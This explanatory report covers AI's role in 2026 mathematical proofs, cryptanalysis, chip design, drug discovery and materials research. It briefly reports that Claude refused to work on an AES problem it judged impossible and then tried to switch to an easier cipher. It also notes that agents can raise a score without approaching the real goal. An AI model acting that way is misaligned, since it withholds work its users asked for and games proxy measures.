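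Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Routine reports of minor incidents could help, because each side could check them and learn how far to trust the other. As of November 17, however, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, how serious an incident must be before one country has to tell the other, or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

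## Mathematics, algorithms and chip design, where computers can check the result

The US and China are competing over AI's ability to invent, which AI has so far shown most clearly in mathematics and computing. In 2026 AI systems settled several famous open problems, and companies built AI-made improvements into their chips. These fields are unusually well suited to AI because a computer can often check a proposed answer within hours.

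### Generate, check and build on the best

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that improves algorithms. Engineers give it a working program and a second program that scores it. A language model proposes changes to the code, and the scoring program tests each new version, so nobody has to read the failures. AlphaEvolve keeps the best versions and gives them to the model as starting points for the next round.

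If g is the cost of generating a candidate, v is the cost of checking it and p is the chance that it works, the average cost of a success is

$$\frac{g+v}{p}$$

Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 works and each costs $1 to generate. If a computer can check a candidate for 10 cents, a success costs $11,000 on average. If an expert has to spend $100 worth of time on each candidate, a success costs $1.01 million. Making generation ten times cheaper cuts the first figure to $2,000 but hardly changes the second. A lab that can check candidates cheaply can therefore keep getting more results from more compute, as long as the model has some chance of producing the right idea.

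Building on the best candidates can matter even more. Suppose a good program needs five separate changes, and the model has a one-in-100 chance of guessing each. Guessing all five at once would take ten billion attempts on average. If the score rises with each correct change, the model can find them one at a time in about 500 attempts.

A proof is harder to score because it is either right or wrong, but agents can divide it into smaller statements and prove those separately. They can also write it in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, so that a small trusted program can check that every step follows from the axioms. People still have to confirm that the theorem is the one they meant to prove, though its statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

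Google DeepMind has used several of its systems together on a geometry problem. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a record of discussions among Lean users, Eric Wieser quotes a paper reporting that AlphaEvolve discovered a general construction for the problem, Deep Think proved it correct, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean.

### Three results from 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For a fluid of constant density, set to 1 here, they are

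$$\partial_t u + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

where u is the fluid's velocity, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity and f is an outside force. Viscosity tends to smooth out motion. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow could still break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000.

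OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a fluid's motion can break down even when the force acting on it stays smooth. Anyone could choose a motion that breaks down and calculate the force it requires, but that force would normally become infinite. In OpenAI's solution, a vortex spirals inward and stretches. The terms that describe its motion become enormous but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

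OpenAI started the search on September 1, 2026, with an unreleased model and groups of agents that could exchange messages and run code. It asked some groups to prove that the motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. It also gave them easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one, on fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the new solution and used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups.

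A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the start, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean. The agents had produced about 130 billion tokens on the problem, or 13 million each. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). People chose the problem and decided where to put the agents once one line of work looked promising, but they did not supply the proof.

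Another OpenAI model settled how the work of multiplying two large matrices, or tables of numbers, grows with their size. The ordinary method takes about n³ multiplications for matrices with n rows and n columns. According to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021), the mathematician Volker Strassen set out in 1969 to prove that two-by-two matrices need eight multiplications, and discovered that seven are enough. Larger matrices can be cut into four blocks and treated as two-by-two matrices, and the blocks can be cut up again. Each doubling of n then multiplies the work by seven, so the work grows in proportion to n raised to the power log₂ 7, or about 2.81.

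| Method | Exponent | Growth in work when n doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 8 times |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7 times |
| Best known in 2024 | 2.371 | 5.2 times |
| OpenAI, 2026 | 2.25 | 4.8 times |

Many researchers expected the best possible exponent for matrix multiplication to be 2, because the product of two n × n matrices alone has n² entries. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how OpenAI's model ruled this out. OpenAI released a method with an exponent of 9/4 on October 2, and several mathematicians soon proved the same bound. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) set out the steps of such a method later that month.

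On November 24 OpenAI published a 111-page proof that no faster method can exist. The proof is by contradiction. If a faster method existed, one could use it repeatedly to shrink a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different, until the network was smaller than a separate theorem allows.

OpenAI reports that it has formalized the result in Lean, for methods that do not use division. Three algebraic geometry manuscripts in the same collection show the value of formalizing a proof. OpenAI had not formalized them, and it withdrew them in October after a sign error was found.

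The third result is an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer verify who sent a message. Its designers, including researchers at Leiden University, meant it to remain secure against quantum computers (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026). HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review.

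HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Researchers had already proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would allow an attack, but they did not know whether anyone could find one efficiently. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found such a symmetry. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage costs. The one researcher involved was not an expert on lattices and mainly gave advice on managing the project. One agent rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work.

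The attack reduces the expected work of breaking HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, from 2^64 steps to 2^38. At a billion steps a second, breaking it would take less than five minutes instead of about 585 years. The larger versions remain impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as intended, which removes much of HAWK's appeal. The designers withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published the attack.

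Anthropic's researchers could test the HAWK attack by running it. They could not run another attack that Mythos Preview found, on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. That attack is 200 to 800 times as fast as the best earlier ones, but it would still require the target to encrypt 2^105 messages, which is impossible. The model found it in a week, at a cost of about $100,000, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. At that rate, checking one such result a week would take about eight researchers.

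The AES attack also required a researcher to keep telling Claude to look for something new. Claude at first would not work on the problem because it considered an improvement impossible, and it later tried to switch to an easier cipher.

AI systems have also disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem about points in the plane (OpenAI's *Model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*), solved two more of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems (OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*), and resolved the Jacobian conjecture. These results are the strongest support so far for the technical part of the invention claim. Experts had failed to solve these problems for decades, so the models cannot have just looked up the answers.

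### What the results are worth

OpenAI spent millions of dollars on a problem with a $1 million prize, which it does not intend to claim. The proof is unlikely to change how engineers design aircraft, because they already work with approximate solutions and a real fluid cannot move infinitely fast. The proof's methods might lead to something useful later, but anyone could use them without paying OpenAI. The company's main return so far is probably publicity for its models.

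The new exponent will not speed up today's computers either. An exponent describes how the work grows as matrices become very large, but it leaves out the constant factor. If a method takes C × n^2.25 multiplications for n × n matrices, it beats the ordinary n³ only when n is larger than C^(4/3). If C is 1,000, the matrices need more than 10,000 rows, a size that computers handle easily. If C is one million, they need more than 100 million rows, and storing one matrix that size at two bytes per entry would take 20 petabytes.

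Even a method with a small constant could perform worse than the ordinary method in practice. Chips spend much of their time and energy moving numbers, which the exponent doesn't measure, and AI chips have circuits designed for the ordinary method. Such a method may also accumulate rounding errors faster.

The lower bound means that any method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, which is about 67 million for n = 4,096. The ordinary method uses 69 billion multiplications, about a thousand times as many. Most of that gap may be impossible to close with any practical method, but researchers now know not to look for an exponent of 2.

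A computer check also cannot establish which results matter. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that the matrix paper contained a second major result, which OpenAI had overlooked and two outside mathematicians noticed after publication. To limit how small the network could become, the model had proved that testing whether all the items in a list are different takes more than a fixed amount of work per item. Nobody had previously proved such a bound for problems of this kind on Boolean circuits, a basic model of computation.

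The HAWK attack has the clearest practical value of the three, because it came before anyone had deployed the scheme. Suppose that replacing a flawed standard after its adoption would cost $1 billion, and that without AI, experts had a 1 percent chance of missing the flaw until then. The attack would be worth $10 million, 100 times its cost. Both figures are invented, but the attack would still recover its cost if the chance were only one in 10,000. Nearly all of the benefit goes to people who would have used HAWK rather than to Anthropic.

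### Improvements already in use

Companies earn more directly from small improvements to systems they already run. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve had been recovering an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources for over a year. If the rule still recovers that share, and Alphabet spends about $130 billion on servers and networking equipment in 2026, the rule would save the equivalent of roughly $900 million of that spending. Google keeps this benefit because it uses the rule in its own data centers.

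AlphaEvolve also made one important part of Gemini's training software 23 percent faster, which cut total training time by 1 percent. This implies that the part took only about a twentieth of the training time.

OpenAI published similar results for chips on November 18, 2026, in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*. The main figures also appear in Ifeng's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026).

| Design | Reported improvement | Stage |
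|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño, OpenAI's own AI chip | Circuit area about 13% smaller in the vector unit and 10% smaller in the matrix unit | Confirmed in tests of the finished silicon |
| AMD's flagship graphics chip | Up to 14% better power, performance and area in key blocks | Some changes in designs recently sent for manufacture |
| AMD's next flagship processor | Single-digit percentage gains in key blocks | Validated by AMD |

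The models rewrote the code that describes the AMD chips' circuits. Engineers can simulate a new version to check that it gives the right answers, and use design software to estimate its size and power use. In Jalapeño, one redesigned multiplier took up about 15 percent less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI started this work in early 2025 with GPT-4o, a much weaker model than those behind the 2026 proofs, so a good automatic check can make even a modest model useful.

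The 14 percent figure is the best result on individual blocks, so the gain for a whole chip will be smaller. If the improved blocks use 30 percent of a chip's power and each needs 14 percent less, the chip saves about 4 percent. OpenAI says the work achieved about a year's normal progress in less than five months, or at least 2.4 times the usual speed. Ferreira (2026), in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, treats that comparison as an allegation. The comparison depends on how much AMD's engineers would have achieved without the models.

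AMD's shares rose 5.3 percent that day, though investors were also reacting to news about the video game Grand Theft Auto VI, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Shares Gain 5.3% as OpenAI Reports Chip-Design Improvements* (2026).

Better chips can train better models, which can then improve the next chips. Models that rewrite circuits also add to the number of chip designers, which earlier chips did not do. This loop is still slow because factories take months to make each new design, and people still direct the work. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, dreams of asking a model for a new graphics chip and going skiing for a couple of days while it designs it. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* describes the company's progress toward that goal and how much work remains.

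### Credit and secrecy

The Navier–Stokes proof led to a dispute over whether OpenAI had benefited from other people's unpublished work. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a method called forcing, which uses the outside force f to make a flow break down. Most experts had considered that term unimportant, according to Scientific American. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with him in a personal capacity, spent about a year extending the method with help from AI models, including OpenAI's. On August 15 they used it to prove that a fluid without viscosity can break down.

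OpenAI began its own search after hearing rumors that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Buckmaster says the company took up the forced version of Navier–Stokes, which few others were pursuing, after it heard about his work. OpenAI says it assigned agents to every version of the problem, and that neither its staff nor its agents saw the work before its release. The company considers it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but cannot rule this out.

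The proofs differ significantly, and for fluids without viscosity, OpenAI solved the version with no outside force. These differences make it unlikely that the agents copied a finished proof. The rumors may still have influenced OpenAI's choice of problem, since even a vague rumor is useful to a lab deciding what thousands of agents should work on. The agents could also have learned the general approach from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's earlier papers, which were public.

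Buckmaster credits the basic idea behind his own proof to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and he thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. Lean can check every step of a proof, but it can't determine who thought of it first. OpenAI argues that people should not claim authorship of a proof that an AI system generated entirely. This rule is reasonable for the new part of a proof, but it doesn't settle how much credit belongs to the people whose ideas the system used.

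The Navier–Stokes dispute gives mathematicians a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves. In the past, someone who published half a solution could expect to have months or years to work on the rest. A lab with 10,000 agents might now finish it within a week. Mathematicians may also stop using a lab's tools for unpublished work, or rush out papers before they are readable. Buckmaster apologized for the quality of his write-ups, which he released early because of the dispute. If many mathematicians respond like this, AI could produce more theorems while slowing the exchange of ideas that leads to them.

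A lab's lead in mathematics can be short-lived. OpenAI released its matrix multiplication method on October 2, and by the end of November outside mathematicians had extended the result from the complex numbers to other number systems, as Maier reports. A lab could protect its lead by keeping a theorem secret, but it would lose the publicity, which is most of what it gains from the theorem. It could more easily profit from a better training method while keeping it secret.

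### Finding a weakness first

A government that broke a widely used signature scheme and kept it secret could forge software updates or impersonate officials until someone else found the flaw. Anthropic instead told HAWK's designers about its research in June, a month before publication, and gave advance copies to the US government and companies.

A secret flaw in a cipher is less valuable when AI makes such flaws easy to find, because other people with similar models can look for the same one. If there were a 20 percent chance each month that someone else would find it, the secret would last about five months on average. But replacing a cipher in billions of devices can take years, so an attacker with even a short head start could do a lot of damage. A lead of a few months in AI could therefore matter much more in cryptography than in pure mathematics. Defenders gain most by using AI to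 attack new schemes before anyone adopts them, when they can simply choose another design.

### Where no automatic check exists

Most research questions have no computer program that can score the answers. A drug has to go through human trials, and a chemist has to make a new material before measuring it. Nobody can run a proposed economic policy 10,000 times and keep the best version. A score that approximates the real goal may help, but AI agents can learn to raise the score without getting closer to the goal.

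When testing is slow and expensive, one AI agent that can tell which ideas to test is worth much more to a lab than 10,000 agents that produce more ideas. Suppose a candidate costs $1 to generate and $1 million to test, and one in ten works. Each success then costs about $10 million. Making generation free would save only $10 per success, while doubling the share of candidates that work would save about $5 million.

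## Medicines designed with AI

Developing a medicine takes many slow, expensive tests. AlphaFold often lets researchers skip one of them, working out a protein's shape in the laboratory, which used to take months or years. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does and which drugs can attach to it. AlphaFold 2, released in 2021, predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence and gives a confidence score for each part.

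### How AlphaFold changed research

AlphaFold's predictions are free, so economists have judged their value by what scientists did after the release rather than by sales. *AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), a study supported by Google DeepMind, compared researchers who built on AlphaFold with others in structural biology. The AlphaFold group submitted 45 to 49 percent more experimentally determined structures but published only 2.5 percent more papers. Patents were 23 to 34 percent more likely to cite the group's work, though other recent advances in the field had a similar effect. Clinical articles were about twice as likely to cite a paper linked to AlphaFold as an ordinary one, but the researchers saw no overall increase in clinical citations.

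These comparisons can't distinguish AlphaFold's effect from a tendency of productive scientists to adopt it first. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein avoided part of this problem by comparing proteins instead of people. Only about 8 percent of the proteins in a large curated catalog had an experimental structure before AlphaFold, so its predictions added much more information about the rest. According to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), papers about proteins without an experimental structure increased by 16 to 25 percent relative to papers about those with one, and by more than 35 percent by 2024.

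Hill and Stein also found that the field as a whole kept depositing experimental structures at about the same rate. This is consistent with the 45 percent increase among AlphaFold's users because they are still a minority. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that papers citing AlphaFold accounted for 20.5 percent of the structures deposited in 2024. Even if AlphaFold caused the users' whole increase, it would have raised the field's total by only about 7 percent, which would be easy to miss.

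AlphaFold has had a clearer effect on which proteins scientists choose to study. Before its release, the share of projects on novel proteins was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline then stopped, mainly for proteins whose shapes AlphaFold predicts with high confidence. Sun and colleagues found that later biomedical papers that use protein structures made a similar shift toward genes without known structures. They found no such shift in a control group of papers that don't use structures.

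Drug companies have not followed yet. Hill and Stein found no statistically significant increase in early experiments that test small molecules against the previously unsolved proteins. They suggest that biologists must first establish that a protein matters in a disease, which its shape alone can't show. AlphaFold is therefore good evidence for the technical part of the invention claim in one step of biology, but its economic value in new medicines is still mostly potential.

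### From target to approval

A drug project starts with a target, usually a protein that contributes to a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that changes what the protein does, then adjust the molecule to make it stronger, safer and easier to absorb. If it does well in cells and animals, the company tests it in people. Phase I checks safety in a small group, phase II is the first real test of whether the drug works in patients, and phase III is a large trial meant to confirm the benefit. A regulator then decides whether to approve the drug.

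AI has sped up the early part of drug development most. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that the company Insilico Medicine took about 18 months to get from choosing a target to a refined molecule, compared with the typical four to five years. Human trials take longer. For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of 10.8 years for the three phases and a less than 5 percent chance that a drug passes all of them.

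If discovery shrinks from four years to one, and trials and approval still take seven, the total time to develop a drug falls from eleven years to eight, a reduction of only about 27 percent.

A higher success rate could be worth much more. The numbers in the table below are invented, though the success rates for phases I and II are close to industry averages. Half of drugs pass phase I, 30 percent of those pass phase II, and 60 percent of those pass phase III. Discovery costs $40 million at the start. Phase I costs $20 million and takes one year, phase II costs $60 million and takes two, and phase III costs $250 million and takes three. Review takes another year. A drug is worth $3 billion on the day it is approved, and investors require a return of 10 percent a year.

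| Change | Years to approval | Approvals per 100 drugs entering trials | Value of a program at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 9 | $3m |
| Discovery takes one year | 8 | 9 | $17m |
| Phase II success rises to 40% | 11 | 12 | $28m |
| Phase II success rises to 60% | 11 | 18 | $78m |
| One-year discovery and 60% phase II success | 8 | 18 | $118m |

Raising the phase II success rate by ten percentage points is worth more here than saving three years, and doubling the rate is worth about five times as much as the time saved. Faster discovery is worth more if it is also cheaper. If discovery cost $10 million instead of $40 million, the second program would be worth $47 million.

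The difference is even larger for patients. If its chemists work faster, a company that sends ten drugs a year into trials will still get about one approval a year, though each drug will arrive three years sooner. The company could start more programs, but each one would need its own trials. Doubling the phase II success rate would double the number of new medicines without more phase I or phase II trials.

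### Results in patients

Much of the optimism about the success rates of AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials comes from a 2024 analysis by the Boston Consulting Group. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that 24 AI-discovered molecules had completed phase I by the end of 2023 and 21 had succeeded, a rate of 88 percent compared with a historical 40 to 65 percent. In phase II the rate fell to about 40 percent, which was typical for the industry. According to ProMarket, the analysts had no phase III results, so they assumed the usual success rate and concluded that AI's net effect was positive but modest.

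BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* gives a more favorable comparison from PitchBook, a financial data company. PitchBook also puts phase II success at 40 percent for companies built around AI, but compares this with a current industry average of 29 percent. But it counted only ten completed trials, presumably all in phase II. Four successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from about 12 to 74 percent, so nobody can tell yet whether AI has improved the odds. The phase I result is firmer, because 21 successes in 24 would be unlikely if the true rate were below about 68 percent.

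*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation for the drop between phases. Phase I mostly tests the molecule, and AI seems to be good at designing molecules that the body tolerates. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on the biology of the disease. Critics add that many AI programs work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely. If so, some of the phase I advantage comes from choosing easier projects. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* warns that companies use "AI-discovered" for anything from a little help finding a molecule to a wholly AI-driven search, and that many outcomes come from the companies' own announcements.

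Insilico's rentosertib is the best test so far of a drug for which AI chose both the target and the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. In a phase IIa trial published in 2025, 71 patients at 21 sites in China took either a placebo or rentosertib on one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and patients tolerated the drug well. It also measured how much air patients could forcefully breathe out after a deep breath. Respiratory Therapy reports that this amount rose by an average of 98.4 milliliters at the highest daily dose and fell by 20.3 milliliters with the placebo.

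The difference of about 119 milliliters is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients. If individual changes typically vary by 180 milliliters, the true benefit could be from roughly zero to 240 milliliters. With 400 patients in each group, the margin of error would shrink to about 25 milliliters either way. The estimate is also suspiciously large compared with the result for nerandomilast, another drug for the disease, which reduced the loss by 68.8 milliliters over a full year in a phase III trial of 1,177 patients, according to AJMC (2025). Insilico's planned phase III trial will follow patients for 52 weeks, long enough to see whether the benefit lasts.

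The most advanced drug linked to AI is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the Japanese company Takeda bought from Nimbus Therapeutics. Nimbus designed it with software from Schrödinger that relies heavily on physics simulation, so it is debatable whether AI designed the drug. In a head-to-head trial, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 35 percent of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 14 percent for Sotyktu, Bristol Myers Squibb's pill for the same target. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should decide whether to approve it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any AI-designed drug, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026).

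Zasocitinib fits the pattern in the success rates. Sotyktu had already shown that acting on the same target can treat psoriasis, so Nimbus only needed its software to find a better molecule. Rentosertib has a new target, so its phase III trial will be a harder test of AI's ability to invent medicines.

Several other programs have failed, for various reasons that also cause drugs designed without AI to fail. Recursion's REC-994 showed limited efficacy, and BenevolentAI cut 30 percent of its staff after disappointing results from its lead drug. *AI in Drug Discovery* recounts that Exscientia stopped a cancer program when a competitor's data suggested that the approach would not work well. Exscientia and its partner Sumitomo had also dropped DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, after phase I, even though it appeared safe. IntuitionLabs reports that Schrödinger halted SGR-2921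 in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths.

### What investors and drug companies pay for

Investors are funding AI drug design before phase III results are in. Isomorphic Labs (2026), which Demis Hassabis founded within Alphabet in 2021 to build on AlphaFold, announced a $5 billion funding round in November. It has raised $7.7 billion since March 2025, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). The company's software estimates how tightly molecules will bind to their targets, so chemists can make and test only the most promising ones. Isomorphic reports positive results in preclinical work on cancer and immune diseases but has not yet started human trials.

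Some of the new money will pay for staff and systems to run those trials. Taking a cancer drug through all three phases costs about $671 million on average, including failed programs and the cost of capital. Isomorphic has raised more than eleven times that, enough to test several drugs and survive some failures. A smaller company with equally good software might have to sell its best molecule before phase II, when buyers still know little about whether it works.

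Large drug companies pay relatively little in advance. In March 2026 Eli Lilly agreed to a deal with Insilico worth up to $2.75 billion, with only $115 million, or 4 percent, upfront, according to IntuitionLabs. The rest normally depends on milestones such as trial results and approvals. If every later payment had a 9 percent chance of coming due, the deal would bring Insilico about $350 million on average, an eighth of the maximum. Early milestones are easier to reach, so the true average could be higher. The same caution applies to Isomorphic's 2024 deals with Lilly and Novartis, worth up to about $3 billion together.

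Other companies sell AI tools for designing drugs. Boltz, which raised $110 million in November, charges drug companies to use its models whether or not a drug succeeds. It has partnerships with six of the 20 largest drug companies.

Frontier AI labs have begun buying biotech start-ups, both to build tools for drug development and to develop drugs of their own. Dogum reports in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* that Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio in April for about $400 million in stock. Anthropic later bought Mithril Medicine, a one-person company working on muscular dystrophy, whose projects became Anthropic's first in-house drug programs. OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio in October to develop agents that help plan studies and development decisions. Owning a drug would let a lab keep more of an invention's value than selling access to a model does, because patents protect medicines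 better than most discoveries. But drug companies could then become reluctant to share unpublished data with a lab that might compete with them.

Patents protect a drug less when AI makes it easy to design another molecule for the same target. Bristol Myers Squibb launched Sotyktu first, in 2022, but gained no lasting lead. Sotyktu's sales reached only $291 million in 2025, while some analysts think zasocitinib, a later drug for the same target, could eventually earn $5 billion a year if regulators approve it for more diseases. If AI keeps improving molecules faster than it improves our understanding of biology, companies may prefer to wait for someone else to prove that a target works, and fewer will pay to test new targets.

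### More ideas than experiments

AI could help with the biology by suggesting better hypotheses. Google's Co-Scientist is a group of agents that search the literature and propose, criticize and rank explanations. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a test by José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London. His team had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads resistance to antibiotics and had not published the answer. Within two days Co-Scientist gave him five possible explanations. The top one was the team's own, that the bacteria acquire tails from viruses and use them to move between host species.

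The ranking matters as much as the idea. If each explanation takes two years to test, a team that starts with the right one needs two years, while a team that tests the five in random order until it finds the right one needs six on average. Co-Scientist may have found clues in the group's earlier papers, but a tool that spots overlooked clues would still be useful. Penadés's team would still have needed its experiments to know that the first explanation was right.

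In a second test, Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis. He chose two and Co-Scientist chose three. Two of Co-Scientist's drugs reduced scarring in human liver tissue grown in the laboratory, and neither of his did. The result is good, but the test was very small. Dividing the five drugs at random would put both of the ones that worked in Co-Scientist's group 30 percent of the time.

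*When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) describes similar work on leukemia, in which one drug that Co-Scientist suggested acted strongly on one line of cancer cells and more weakly on two others. Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, also reads the results of each experiment and proposes the next one. It identified ripasudil, an existing eye drug, as a possible treatment for a common cause of vision loss. People still carried out the experiments, and no trial has yet shown that either drug helps patients with these diseases.

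Google DeepMind concludes that ideas are becoming easy to generate, while testing them remains slow and costly. Robots can do some of the work, but cells still need time to grow. Zitnik (2026) adds in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a biomedical test often gives only part of an answer, unlike the computer checks that let AI improve programs by trial and error. A drug can fail because the target was wrong, the dose was too low or the trial enrolled the wrong patients, and the result may not show which.

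Google DeepMind wants governments to rent out more laboratory space and pay for automated laboratories. It also funds some experiments for scientists who use Co-Scientist. The company has a commercial interest in its advice to governments, since its idea-generating tools are worth more when someone else pays for the testing. The advice is still sound if laboratories are already short of capacity.

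### How soon AI could cure most diseases

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the 5 to 10 years after it arrives, enough to prevent or cure most major diseases. Dogum, who edits a trade publication on drug discovery, is highly doubtful that this will happen in the next ten years, because too much about biology remains unknown.

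Trials and review alone make it hard to deliver new drugs within ten years. A drug that spends seven years in trials and review has to enter phase I within three years to reach patients in ten. To reach them within five, it would have to be in trials already. At nine approvals per 100 drugs, 100 new cures would require about 1,100 candidates. In the 2024 analysis, only 67 of the 6,147 drugs in clinical development were AI-discovered.

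Amodei's best reply is that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The number of patients needed in each group of a simple trial is roughly

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where Δ is the drug's average benefit and σ is how much results vary between patients. If the benefit is a quarter of σ, each group needs about 256 patients. If it is half of σ, 64 are enough. A drug that works twice as well therefore needs a quarter as many patients, and a smaller trial can enroll them sooner.

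Better trial design can have the same effect. If a drug helps one patient in four, and AI can identify a group in which half would benefit, the average benefit doubles and the trial again needs about a quarter as many patients. Pathos AI raised $237 million in October, partly to help choose patients for cancer trials this way. Companies could use this approach for any drug, including those that people designed.

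Simulation could save more time if it predicted failures before a trial began. AlphaFold makes this seem possible, but it learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures. No comparable public collection records in detail how human bodies respond to new drugs, and each trial adds only one drug's results. Researchers can already use models that predict binding or toxicity to rule out bad candidates, but predicting whether blocking a new target will slow a disease over several years is much harder.

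Regulators could also decide faster, but the FDA expects to take about six months to review zasocitinib, so even an instant decision would save little of an eleven-year process. Requiring less evidence would save more time but could let dangerous drugs through. However well a drug works, a company has to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000.

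Some trials also have to last as long as the disease takes to develop. A company testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's must wait for people in the untreated group to become ill. It could measure an early warning sign in the blood instead, but researchers would first have to show that improving the sign prevents the disease.

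## New materials, robotic laboratories and a withdrawn study

AI might deliver new materials sooner than new medicines, because a company can test a battery material without waiting years to see how patients respond. But a material still has to pass several stages after a computer proposes it, and most disputes about AI in this field are about which stage a result has reached.

| Stage | What it takes | Rough time for the step |
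|---|---|---|
| Predicted structure | A calculation that the arrangement of atoms should be stable | Minutes to days |
| Made sample | A recipe that works, and measurements that rule out known compounds | A week to several months |
| Useful material | Tests showing that it does some job well | Months to years |
| Product sold | A factory that can make it cheaply and reliably, and customers | Often a decade or more |

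The White House's 2011 plan for its Materials Genome Initiative said that new materials usually take about 10 to 20 years to go from first research to first use. Some compounds take much longer. Chemists made lithium cobalt oxide in the 1950s, John Goodenough's group at Oxford showed in 1980 that it works as a battery electrode, and Sony began selling batteries containing it in 1991. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* that most breakthroughs come from exploring compounds that chemists already know. They add that chemists usually call a compound a material only once it has shown some use.

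### GNoME's list of crystals

In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its AI system GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals. *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) described 380,000 of them as stable materials that could power future technologies. According to 404 Media, the company compared the result to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge.

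GNoME estimates the energy of a proposed arrangement of atoms, and a slower quantum-mechanical calculation then checks the promising ones. A crystal counts as stable if its energy is lower than that of any mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition. If the best known mixture has an energy of −200 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom and the new crystal has −220, the crystal is stable by 20 meV. If someone then finds another compound that lowers the mixture's energy to −230, the crystal no longer counts as stable. This is why 2.2 million of GNoME's crystals are stable relative to the compounds in an earlier database, but only 380,000 remain stable when they are also compared with one another.

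Cheetham and Seshadri examined 250 entries in a smaller GNoME archive and ten random ones from the full list. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that were novel, credible and useful. All ten random entries had close relatives in the standard database of known crystals. With a sample of only ten, that result would not be very unlikely even if about a quarter of the full list lacked such relatives. But more than a tenth of the full list contains highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, which few manufacturers could use.

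Their main objection is that GNoME gives each element its own place in the crystal, while in a hot furnace similar atoms often swap places at random. Disorder has an advantage because there are so many more disordered arrangements than ordered ones. If two elements share a set of sites equally, the advantage per site is

$$kT\ln 2$$

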